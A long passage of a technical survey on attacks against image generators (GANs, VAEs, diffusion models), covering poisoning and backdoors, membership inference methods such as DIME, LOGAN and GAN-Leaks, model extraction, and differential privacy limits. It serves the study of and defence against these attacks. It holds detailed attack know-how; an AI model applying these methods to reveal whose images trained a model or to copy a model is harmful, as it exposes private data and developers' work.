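# Attacks on generative models: injected samples, membership inference and model extraction

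## How the three kinds of model work and what an attacker can reach

A generative model learns patterns from a collection of examples, such as photographs or drawings, and then produces new items that resemble them. Image generators have mostly used three designs: generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders (VAEs) and diffusion models. Stable Diffusion and many other systems that turn written descriptions into pictures are built on diffusion models.

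Attackers can target such a model in three ways. Poisoning means placing chosen samples in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. If the resulting behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular feature, that feature is called a trigger and the behaviour is called a backdoor. Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to decide whether an item was in its training data (a member) or not (a non-member). Model extraction means building a copy of the model from its outputs, or recovering its weights, the numerical values it learned during training.

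Researchers first developed these attacks on classifiers, which return a label and a confidence score, and much of the early work on membership inference and model extraction used that score. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* that a generator returns only an image. An attacker therefore has to find a signal elsewhere, and where to look depends on how the model learns.

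### Training and sampling

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator G takes a vector of random numbers z, the latent code, and turns it into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training sets them against each other:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

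The first term is high when D gives real images high scores, and the second is high when D gives generated images low scores. At each step, the training program draws a batch of real images and a batch of latent codes, then adjusts D's weights to raise the sum and G's weights to lower it. With networks of unlimited capacity, training would converge to the point where G reproduces the data distribution and D outputs ½ for every image. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs, this result does not carry over to practice, where training adjusts a network's parameters rather than the function itself. Developers also change G's half of the formula, because G stops learning once D confidently classifies G's images as generated.

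For a fixed generator G, the best possible discriminator computes p_r(x) / (p_r(x) + p_g(x)), where p_r is the distribution of the training data and p_g is that of the generator. *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hu and Pang, 2021) restates this formula for its attacks. A discriminator that has overfitted will therefore tend to rate its own training images above other real images. Developers usually discard the discriminator after training, since producing an image takes only a latent code and one pass through G, so outsiders are least likely to get the network that reveals most about which images were in the training set.

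A VAE has two networks as well, but they cooperate. The encoder compresses an image x into a distribution over latent codes, given by a mean and a spread, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Ideally training would maximise the probability that the model assigns to each training image, but computing that probability would take a sum over every possible code. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, maximise a lower bound instead, the evidence lower bound:

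$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}[\log p_\theta(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

Here q is the encoder and p(x|z) the decoder. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution departs from a fixed prior p(z), normally a standard Gaussian. Because of this penalty, a user can draw a code from the Gaussian, run the decoder alone and get a plausible new image. The gap between the bound and the true probability depends on how good the encoder is. An attacker who uses the bound as a membership signal therefore measures a mix of how well the model fits the image and how well the encoder performs on it.

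Diffusion models learn to remove noise. The training program takes an image x_0, draws Gaussian noise ε and mixes them in proportions that depend on a step number t:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The factor ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps, and their noise schedule leaves about 0.6% of the original image's amplitude in x_t at the end. A network ε_θ, the denoiser, receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Training minimises its squared error over random images, steps and noise:

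$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\varepsilon}\left[\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\right]$$

To generate, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, each time subtracting part of the predicted noise and adding back a little fresh noise. A faster variant, the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), uses the same trained network. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes DDIM as skipping steps, with some loss of quality. DDIM's usual form also adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the result. This helps attackers because they get the same result when they repeat a measurement.

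The noise-prediction loss is useful for testing membership because an attacker can compute it for any image with only the denoiser. The attacker adds noise to the image, runs the denoiser to predict that noise, and compares the prediction with the noise added. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) derives in closed form what a perfect denoiser would compute for a finite training set. A GAN without its discriminator does not provide a comparable loss for each image.

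### Stable Diffusion, fine-tuning and adapters

Running a denoiser on full-size images takes a lot of computation. In 2021, training a strong model often took hundreds of GPU days, and producing 50,000 samples took about five days on one high-end GPU. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced this computation by training the diffusion model to denoise small latent arrays instead of pixels. An autoencoder, trained once and separately, compresses images into these arrays.

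Stable Diffusion is the best-known model of this type, and it joins three networks. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* gives the details for the first version. The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, and stays fixed. The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and then expands it again. The autoencoder reduces each side of the image by a factor of 8, so that a picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours becomes an array of 64 by 64 by 4, with 48 times fewer numbers. Generation then runs as follows:

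1. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors.
2. The program draws a random latent array.
3. The U-Net denoises the array step by step. Its cross-attention layers let each position in the array draw on the vectors of the prompt.
4. The decoder turns the finished array into an image, in one pass.

The loss is the one above, except that the denoiser works on noisy latents and also receives the encoded prompt. People often call the autoencoder "the VAE", which is slightly misleading. Rombach and colleagues tried a version with only a slight Kullback–Leibler penalty, and the codes that the decoder turns into new pictures come from the diffusion model rather than a Gaussian prior.

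Each network has its own training data, so a membership test on the denoiser reveals nothing about the images that trained the text encoder. An attacker who tampers with the text encoder can change the pictures without touching the denoiser. Later versions kept the same design but enlarged the parts. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a U-Net three times larger and a second text encoder.

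Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new data, usually a much smaller set. CompVis trained Stable Diffusion v1 in stages of this kind. It started with an English-language part of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, then continued for 515,000 more steps on a subset filtered for size, watermarks and estimated aesthetic quality. An image that passed the filter could therefore be used in more than one stage. CompVis also did not remove duplicates, and reports some memorisation of images that appear repeatedly in the data. Members of the training set therefore differ greatly in how many times the model was trained on them.

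Adjusting every weight of a large model is costly, and many people who fine-tune use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it for language models. The method freezes the original weight matrix W and trains only a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For an input x the layer then computes

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and B and A have rank 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. On the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first, and BA can later be added into W without extra computation when the model runs, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes. A LoRA adapter is a small file that its maker can share without the base model. An attacker who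 wants to plant a behaviour benefits from the same savings. After merging, a user who lacks the original weights cannot subtract them to see what the adapter added.

### From data collection to paid access

Who can do what depends on the stage a model has reached.

| Stage | Who gets a chance | Poisoning | Membership tests | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | anyone whose images end up in the dataset | plants samples, but has no say in the training | no model exists yet | no model exists yet |
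| Training and fine-tuning | the developer, a contractor, the maker of an adapter | controls data and loss, so can plant a backdoor directly | already knows the data | already holds the weights |
| Sharing of weights | anyone who downloads or re-uploads the files | can alter the weights and publish them again | measures the denoiser's loss on any image | downloads the files |
| Paid access | any customer | none, unless the provider trains on customers' uploads | works from returned images | trains a substitute on the outputs |

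Truong and colleagues identify the field's openness as its weak point because developers gather data from sources anyone can write to and users take pretrained weights from public platforms such as Hugging Face. A stranger who posts a picture on the web cannot control whether anyone collects it or whether its caption survives the filters. An attacker who runs the training, however, can change both the data and the loss function, and Sun and colleagues count both kinds of change as poisoning. Because these attackers have such different access, their success rates should not be ranked together.

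*Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access for the stages after training. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the final images, which the survey rates as the hardest case for the attacker and the most realistic. Gray-box access adds the U-Net's intermediate outputs at each step. White-box access means having the weights, architecture and code, as everyone does once a developer publishes a model.

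Papers define the middle level, gray-box access, differently. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who reads out what the U-Net predicts while an image forms. Do and Alabi assume more access, letting the attacker submit any noisy input with any step number and receive the predicted noise. They imagine a hosted service with such an interface, but an ordinary text-to-image service seems to have little reason to offer one, since its customers want pictures. In practice, most gray-box results probably apply to models whose weights are already public, where the attacker chooses not to use everything available.

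Hu and Pang list four things an attacker trying to copy a GAN may have: images the owner has released, the ability to query the generator with chosen latent codes, some of the real training data, and the discriminator. A customer can have the first two, but the others require a leak or a careless release.

### The membership game and its scores

To compare membership tests, researchers fix the rules of a game between a challenger and an attacker. In Do and Alabi's version it runs like this:

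1. The challenger draws a training set from some population of images and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads the challenger picks an image at random from the training set, and on tails draws a fresh one from the same population that is not in the set.
3. The challenger hands the image to the attacker without revealing the result of the flip.
4. The attacker queries the model a limited number of times and answers "member" or "non-member".
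5. The attacker wins if the answer matches the coin.

The members and non-members must come from the same population because otherwise an attacker could tell them apart without querying the model, for example if the members were oil paintings and the non-members holiday snaps. The rules also favour the attacker by allowing the test to be tuned on other images whose membership is known. An artist who suspects that a company trained on her work seldom has a list of confirmed members.

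Nearly every attack boils the model's responses down to one score per image and calls the image a member if the score passes a threshold. Two rates then describe the result. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test calls members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. A looser threshold raises both. From these rates researchers compute three summary figures:

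- Attack success rate (ASR) in Do and Alabi's sense is the best value of ½(TPR + 1 − FPR) over all thresholds. Guessing gives 0.5.
- AUROC, or AUC, is the chance that a random member scores as more member-like than a random non-member. Guessing again gives 0.5.
- TPR at 1% FPR is the share of members caught when the threshold lets through at most 1% of non-members. Guessing gives 1%.

ASR and AUROC can look splendid while the last figure is dismal. Suppose a test ranks 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from most to least member-like, and the order comes out as follows (the numbers are invented):

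| Rank | Images |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 members |
| 6–105 | 100 non-members |
| 106–1,100 | 995 members |
| 1,101–2,000 | 900 non-members |

The 100 non-members near the top might be blank skies and white backgrounds, which any denoiser handles well whether or not it was trained on them. Five members outrank all 1,000 non-members and the other 995 outrank 900 of them, so the AUROC is (5 × 1,000 + 995 × 900) / 1,000,000, or about 0.90. With the threshold after rank 1,100, the test catches every member at an FPR of 10%, for an ASR of 0.95. But an FPR of 1% allows only ten false alarms, which puts the threshold at rank 15. There the test finds only five of the 1,000 members, a TPR of 0.5%, while random guessing would find about ten.

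A test with a low AUROC can still identify some members with few false positives. For example, a test that ranks 100 of the 1,000 members at the very top and everything else at random has an AUROC of only 0.55, but it identifies about 11% of members at 1% FPR. This test is far better for anyone who wants to accuse a company of using a particular picture.

Even a low false positive rate may not be enough outside the membership inference game, because real candidates are not equally likely to be members and non-members. If 100 of 10,000 candidate images are members, a test with a true positive rate of 5% at a false positive rate of 1% flags 5 members and 99 non-members, so about 19 in 20 flagged images are not members.

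Copying and poisoning call for a measure of whole sets of images, and most researchers use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. A pretrained image classifier, Inception, converts every image into a vector of features. For each of the two sets one computes the mean m and covariance matrix C of these vectors, and then

$$\text{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

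A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) means that two sets of images are more alike. Researchers use it to check that a backdoored model still makes normal pictures from clean inputs. Hu and Pang use it to compare a copied GAN's outputs with the victim's outputs (accuracy) and with the victim's training data (fidelity). The score depends on the reference set. For the same model, Ho and colleagues report an FID of 3.17 against the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 5.24 against its test images. FID also doesn't detect copying, so a model that returned its training images unchanged would score almost perfectly.

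### Four kinds of evidence

Theoretical results hold for every model that satisfies certain assumptions, such as a perfect denoiser or a stated amount of noise added during training. They can explain why a leak exists and sometimes put an upper bound on its size, but they don't show how far a real network is from meeting the assumptions.

In a controlled experiment, the researcher trains the model or plants the poison, and therefore knows the right answer for every image. Researchers can compute a TPR or an FPR without guesswork only in this setting because, as Do and Alabi note, outsiders cannot observe true membership in a deployed model. These experiments are usually small in scale. Many use small models, or models trained for many passes over few images, which should make members easier to spot than in a model trained only a handful of times on each of a billion images.

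Audits test a large model as its developer released it, which avoids the problem of scale but makes suitable non-members hard to find. For Stable Diffusion v1, the members come from the public collection used to train it. Images from outside that collection may differ in date, subject or file format, and a test can appear to detect membership when it is only detecting those differences. A generated picture that closely matches a known training image is much stronger evidence of membership, but this evidence is available only for images that the model reproduces.

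The only evidence of what people have actually done comes from observing services, markets and courts. Examples include poisoned files on a public platform, a provider accusing a customer of copying, and a judge's finding on what a model contains. These observations can't show how often attacks happen, because unnoticed backdoors and privately kept copies leave no record. A short list of incidents could mean few attacks or many undetected ones. Courts also decide legal questions, so "the model contains a copy" may mean something different in a judgment than in a membership test.

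## What theory predicts about leaks of training data

For any finite set of training images, one can calculate a perfect denoiser's output exactly. A model with such a denoiser would generate only copies of its training images. Theorists have therefore tried to explain why real models usually produce new images, and how much training it takes before they begin to copy. A membership test called DIME is based on the same calculation.

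### The best possible denoiser

Suppose there are n training images, x_1 to x_n, and the denoiser receives a noisy array g, made from one of them with noise of variance σ² = 1 − ᾱ_t. Any of the n images could have produced g, given the right noise: for image x_i, the noise would have to be (g − √ᾱ_t x_i)/σ. Gaussian noise is more often small than large, so images close to g are likelier sources than distant ones. The guess with the lowest average squared error is the average of the n possible noises, each weighted by the probability that its image was the source. Do and Alabi derive this by minimising the loss separately at each g, which gives

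$$\hat\varepsilon^*(g) = \frac{g - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,m(g)}{\sigma}, \qquad m(g) = \sum_{i=1}^n r_i(g)\,x_i, \qquad r_i(g) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|g-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\|g-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

The weights r_i are a softmax over negative squared distances, so they sum to 1 and the training images nearest to g dominate the blend m(g). This blend is the clean image that the denoiser implicitly reconstructs.

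If the training set is two one-pixel images, with values −1 and +1, and we treat the scaling factor √ᾱ_t as 1, the formula reduces to m(x) = tanh(x/σ²). With a noise variance of 0.25, this is tanh(4x), a fairly smooth curve from −1 to +1. At low noise, the perfect denoiser returns almost exactly the nearest training image. With a variance of 0.01, for example, the formula becomes tanh(100x), and even an input of 0.05, almost halfway between the two images, gives 0.9999.

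Generation ends at low noise, so each run ends on a training image. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) describes this last stage as nearest-neighbour retrieval. More data would help only if the number of images grew exponentially with the dimension of the data (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025, *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*), and no image collection is that large.

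### Why trained models stop short of copying

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) sorts the explanations into three groups. The network may have too few parameters to represent a function that jumps at every boundary between neighbouring training images. Its architecture may favour smoother functions. Or training may not reach the perfect denoiser, because its steps are too large to settle there or because the developer stops early.

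The best measurements concern early stopping. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey faces from the CelebA dataset. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. For a network with 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces in the set. Copies appeared after roughly 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000. If training stops between these two points, the model generates good faces that are not copies, and this window grows linearly with the size of the dataset. By these figures, a set of fewer than about 330 faces has no such window.

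Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, explain the linear growth with a simplified network, one so wide that its weights barely move during training. Such a network learns a fixed set of patterns, each at its own speed. If there are n images of d pixels and the network sees each image with m different draws of noise, a pattern of strength λ (an eigenvalue of a matrix that compares all the noisy inputs) takes a training time of about

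$$\tau_\lambda \sim \frac{nm}{d\,\lambda}$$

Patterns that run through the whole dataset, such as the general layout of a face, have a strength proportional to nm/d, so n cancels and the time to learn them stays constant. Patterns that link an image to its own noisy versions have a strength proportional to m alone, and learning them takes a time proportional to n/d. Roughly, every image contributes to the features that faces share, while an image's own details depend on that image alone, whose share of the average loss is 1/n.

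To test this, Urfin and colleagues trained an ordinary U-Net on 256 faces while penalising the weak patterns. The network produced no copies in 10,000 steps, whereas about half of an unpenalised network's outputs were copies by then. The penalty did not worsen the loss on unseen faces. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in small models. The penalty looks impractical as a defence, though, because the matrix has a row for every noisy version of every training image.

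Other experiments from 2026 agree on the trend:

- *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) fits the onset of memorization to a power of the dataset size and finds exponents of 1.0 to 1.1, both for diffusion models built on transformers and for GPT-style models, which predict the next token.
- Marion and Wu trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. The onset again grew in proportion to the number of images, and larger networks reached it sooner.
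- In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), the widest network had memorised over 95% of its data after 4,000 passes, while a network a sixteenth as wide had barely reached 10% after 100,000.
- On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) finds that a model with more parameters needs a larger training set before it stops memorising.

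According to Marion and Wu, large models do not memorise their training data because developers stop training long before memorisation begins. They consider the question "largely resolved", but say it is unclear whether all their findings carry over to larger models and datasets. In their runs, larger networks produced better images but also started copying earlier, so a developer who enlarges a model to improve quality narrows the gap between the end of training and the start of copying.

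Two studies disagree about whether a network memorises an image after processing it a certain number of times. The number of times it processes each image is the number of steps times the batch size, divided by the number of training images, n. With a fixed batch size, an onset of memorisation proportional to n could therefore just reflect repetition. Bonnaire and colleagues reject this explanation because the onset still grew with n when the network processed every image at every step. But Marion and Wu found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps to the onset, as expected if repetition determines it. The two groups used different optimisers and very different batch sizes, which may explain the disagreement.

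All these laws describe sets of distinct images, but the training data of web-scale models contain many duplicates. An image that occurs hundreds of times has a correspondingly larger share of the loss, and the theory gives no reason to think that the size of the rest of the collection protects it as well as it protects an image that occurs once.

### Leaks without copies

A model can reveal which images it was trained on without reproducing any of them. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues solve a simplified model mathematically and find three phases of training. In the first, the denoiser learns the general structure of the data. In the second, it adds narrow bumps around each training image, which drive the training loss towards zero but don't affect the pictures it generates. It copies training images only in the third phase. The simplified model is a crude stand-in for an image generator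 because it can produce at most a Gaussian approximation of the data, and it loses even that structure in the second phase.

Still, the order of events matches what Bonnaire and colleagues saw in U-Nets, where the loss on training images fell below the loss on unseen images some time before the first copies appeared. A membership test queries the denoiser right beside the candidate image, where those narrow bumps would be. Checking a model's outputs for copies therefore probably underestimates what such a test can find.

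### DIME: bias and crowding

Do and Alabi start from the perfect denoiser and ask how well it reconstructs a candidate image x*. They submit the candidate scaled but without noise, so that g = √ᾱ_t x*. Now draw a training image at random, with the weights r_i(g) as probabilities, and let Y be its scaled version. The expected squared distance between Y and the scaled candidate splits exactly into two parts:

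$$\mathbb{E}\|Y-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^*\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}[Y]-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^*\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\text{tr}\,\text{Cov}(Y)}_{\text{crowding}}$$

The bias is the distance from the candidate to the blend of training images. Crowding is how widely the images in that blend are spread around their own average. In the example with training points at −1 and +1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the values are:

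| Candidate | Status | Reconstruction tanh(4x) | Bias | Crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | member | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | non-member | 0.964 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 0 | non-member | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Bias alone correctly separates 1 from 0.5, but it fails at 0. The two training points lie equally far on either side of 0, so their average equals the candidate, and the non-member gets a better score than the member. The crowding at 0 is 1, which reveals the mistake. In a real dataset, the same mistake could happen with a new picture surrounded by many similar training pictures. Do and Alabi show that earlier tests, including SecMI and PIA, measure some form of the bias and ignore crowding.

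An attacker does not have the training set and must estimate both quantities from the denoiser's answers. The bias equals σ times the length of the predicted noise vector, so DIME averages that length over several slightly shifted copies of the candidate. To estimate crowding, it compares these answers with the answer at the unshifted candidate and measures how far the predicted noise moves in the direction of the shift. For small shifts the expected value is

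$$\frac{d}{\sigma} - \frac{V}{\sigma^3}$$

where d is the number of pixel values and V the crowding. In the example this is 2 − 8V: about 2 at the member, 1.4 at the candidate 0.5, and −6 at the candidate 0. DIME then adds the two estimates with a weight tuned on images of known membership. The cheapest version needs two queries to the denoiser.

Do and Alabi compared DIME with earlier tests on five datasets. On all five, the strongest earlier test was SimA, which uses the size of the predicted noise. The table gives SimA's best result across all the numbers of queries tested.

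| Dataset | Training images | TPR at 1% FPR: SimA | DIME, 2 queries | DIME, 31 queries | AUROC: SimA | DIME, 31 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 17.0% | 30.9% | 50.8% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 19.0% | 22.8% | 24.8% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| STL10-U | 10,000 | 80.9% | 86.2% | 98.0% | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| CelebA | 30,000 | 12.9% | 11.6% | 18.8% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet | about 1.3 million | 9.3% | 14.3% | 15.3% | 0.89 | 0.93 |

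DIME barely improves the AUROC on CIFAR-10 but triples the share of members found at 1% FPR. This would be expected if crowding mainly removes a small group of non-members ranked highest by bias. But the tables do not include DIME with crowding switched off, so some of the gain could come from other differences between the tests.

The ImageNet row deserves more caution than the others because its non-members come from ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected years later by imitating the original procedure. For the other four datasets, members and non-members come from the same pool.

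### Real networks are not optimal denoisers

DIME's formulas hold for the perfect denoiser, which would produce only copies of its training data. A working image generator must therefore fall short of it. The test can succeed only to the extent that training has brought the network closer to the perfect denoiser, and Do and Alabi leave the size of the remaining gap as an open problem.

For the perfect denoiser, the difference between members and non-members should be clearest at the lowest noise. In Do and Alabi's measurements, the ImageNet model, with about 550 million parameters, does leak most at early, low-noise steps. For the four smaller models, with about 35 million parameters each, the success of the test hardly depends on the step. Do and Alabi attribute this to capacity, since a small network cannot reproduce the sharp jumps between neighbouring images. That is plausible, though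 the ImageNet model also differs in resolution, architecture and its use of class labels.

The two are closer when the training set is small relative to the network. In *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (Hu and Pang, 2023), a plain test on the loss found every one of 1,000 training faces at an FPR of 0.01%, but it became weaker as the training set grew. The test also does best on the smallest dataset in the table above. The theory also assumes a model that receives no text, so Do and Alabi say it does not apply directly to models that work from captions, including Stable Diffusion.

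### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on how close the network is to the perfect denoiser. It is a property of the training procedure, which has to be random. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one more image, x. The procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

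$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε means that adding one image hardly changes which models are likely to come out.

The limit on membership tests follows in one step. Choose any test, and let S be the set of trained models for which it calls x a member. If x was in the training data, the probability of landing in S is the true-positive rate. If x was not, the probability of landing in S is the false-positive rate. Hence

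$$\text{TPR} \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR} + \delta$$

This limit applies to every test, including tests that read the weights and tests that nobody has invented yet. With ε = 1, δ close to 0 and an FPR of 1%, no test can find more than 2.7% of members. The limit rises quickly with ε, reaching 55% at ε = 4. At ε = 10, the formula gives a number far above 100%, so it no longer sets a useful limit.

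The usual way to get the guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It computes each training image's adjustment to the weights separately, shortens any adjustment that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum. Do and Alabi trained models on 1,000 CelebA faces using DP-SGD with ε at 1, 4 and 10, and one without it. On the unprotected model, five tests reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87, and DIME found 22.4% of members at 1% FPR. With DP-SGD, every test at every ε had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.53, and none found more than 1.8% of members.

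The result at ε = 10 is curious because the bound guarantees no meaningful protection at that value. The five tests may fall far short of the worst case that the bound describes. The models may also have learned very little, since the added noise obscures the images' contribution more when there are fewer of them, and 1,000 is very few. Do and Alabi report no measure of image quality for these models, so their results cannot be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

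Hu and Pang did look at quality. DP-SGD weakened their attacks as well, but they judged that it "sacrifice[s] too much model utility". Their models were also trained on only 1,000 images and were not very good even without protection, with an FID on faces between 20 and 93, depending on the type of model. Neither experiment shows how much quality would be lost with millions of images, where the same noise is spread over far more data.

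The guarantee also covers only one training item at a time. If an image appears four times in the data, the bound for all four copies together uses 4ε, and at ε = 1 the limit at 1% FPR rises from 2.7% to 55%. Something similar applies to a person who appears in many different photographs. Do and Alabi avoided this complication by keeping all pictures of the same person on one side of the split between members and non-members. To protect people or artists rather than single files, a developer would have to group the pictures by person or artist and apply the guarantee to each group during training.

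## Membership inference on GANs and VAEs in the laboratory

Researchers tested GANs and VAEs for membership leaks several years before they tested diffusion models. They could not compute a loss from a GAN's generator, so they scored each candidate with the discriminator or by how closely the generator could reproduce it.

### Reading the discriminator

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first membership attacks on generative models. An attacker who has the whole GAN scores every candidate with the discriminator and labels the n highest-scoring candidates as members. Hayes and colleagues assume the attacker knows n, the size of the training set.

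An attacker who sees only the victim model's outputs must train their own discriminator. To do this, they collect images the victim generates and train a local GAN on them as if they were real photographs. The local discriminator learns to accept images like these. If they cluster around the victim's training data, it should also give the training images high scores. The attack produces a rough copy of the victim as a by-product.

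The table shows the share of named images that really were members. The victim was DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN.

| Dataset | Guessing | With the victim's discriminator | With outputs only | With outputs and 30% of members and non-members known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (faces) | 10% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% | 37% | 58% |
| Retina scans | 20% | 95% | 22% | 81% |

For the faces, 40% means that the attacker named 1,323 images as members and was right about roughly 530. The other 790 or so were nearly 7% of the non-members, which gives a TPR of 40% at an FPR of nearly 7%. The attack did much better than guessing, but it raised far too many false alarms to justify accusing anyone. On the retina scans, the discriminator had memorised nearly everything, yet the attack on outputs revealed almost nothing about membership without extra knowledge.

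How much the discriminator revealed depended on its design and on the length of training. With BEGAN, whose discriminator is an autoencoder, the attack found 62% of the faces but only 19% of the CIFAR-10 members. With a hybrid of DCGAN and a VAE, it found 10–20% of the CIFAR-10 members for about the first 250 passes over the data, then climbed to 80% by pass 400. This resembles the delay before diffusion models start to copy, but GANs of this period also needed hundreds of passes to produce good pictures, so stopping early would have made the pictures worse.

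### Counting nearby samples

Hayes and colleagues also tried something simpler, the average distance from a candidate to the victim's outputs, and it did no better than guessing. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks Against Generative Models*, got a similar idea to work by ignoring all outputs except those very close to the candidate. Their Monte Carlo attack draws n samples g_1 to g_n from the model and computes

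$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\left[d(g_i, x) \leq r\right]$$

which is the share of samples within a distance r of the candidate x. To set r, the attacker finds the distance from each candidate to its nearest sample and takes the median, so that about half of the candidates have a sample in range. The choice of distance d matters a great deal. Comparing images by their main components of variation worked best, while comparing colour histograms gave nothing.

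The reconstruction attack works only on VAEs and requires both the encoder and the decoder. The attacker encodes the candidate image, draws many latent codes from the resulting distribution, decodes each one and measures its distance to the original. The score is the average distance. A small average suggests that the candidate was in the training set, because VAE training minimises this reconstruction error on the training images.

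Hilprecht and colleagues ran two tests. In the test of single images, the attacker gets 100 members and 100 non-members, mixed together, and must pick out the members. In the test of sets, the same images come in two groups, and a regulator must say which group came from the training data. The regulator scores all 200 images and chooses the group with more images among the 100 highest scores. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both tests. The table shows the accuracy for victim models trained on about a tenth of each dataset, or 5,000 to 6,000 images. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes.

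| Victim and attack | Fashion-MNIST, single | Fashion-MNIST, sets | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, discriminator | 51.5% | 60% | 97.6% | 100% |
| GAN, Monte Carlo | 51.6% | 70% | 51.3% | 65% |
| VAE, Monte Carlo | 54.3% | 90% | 51.8% | 72.5% |
| VAE, reconstruction | 56.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 100% |

A test with 57% accuracy on single images is almost always right about sets of images. On average, 57 of the 100 highest-scoring images are members. If the scores are independent, that number has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so it falls below 50 only about once in 40 trials. A regulator can therefore reach a strong verdict with a weak test, but only if the comparison group comes from the same population as the suspected group. Any difference between the groups other than membership would also add up over 100 images.

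On CIFAR-10, both models produced pictures too blurry to show recognisable objects, so the Monte Carlo attack had little success. But attacks using the discriminator and the VAE's reconstructions identified nearly every member, so poor pictures don't mean that a model has memorised little.

### Searching for the closest output

Membership inference by counting generated samples leaves most of them unused. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) instead scores a candidate by its distance to the closest image that the generator can make. An attacker who sees only outputs uses the closest of 20,000 samples. If the service lets customers choose the latent code, the attacker can repeatedly adjust the code to bring the image closer to the candidate. An attacker who has the generator's weights can calculate which change to the code reduces the distance fastest, so the search takes less computation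 and is more accurate.

Some images are easy for any generator, such as a plain face on a plain background. Chen and colleagues correct for this by training a reference model G_r on related images that do not include the candidates. They then subtract its distance from that of the victim G_v:

$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = L(x, G_v) - L(x, G_r)$$

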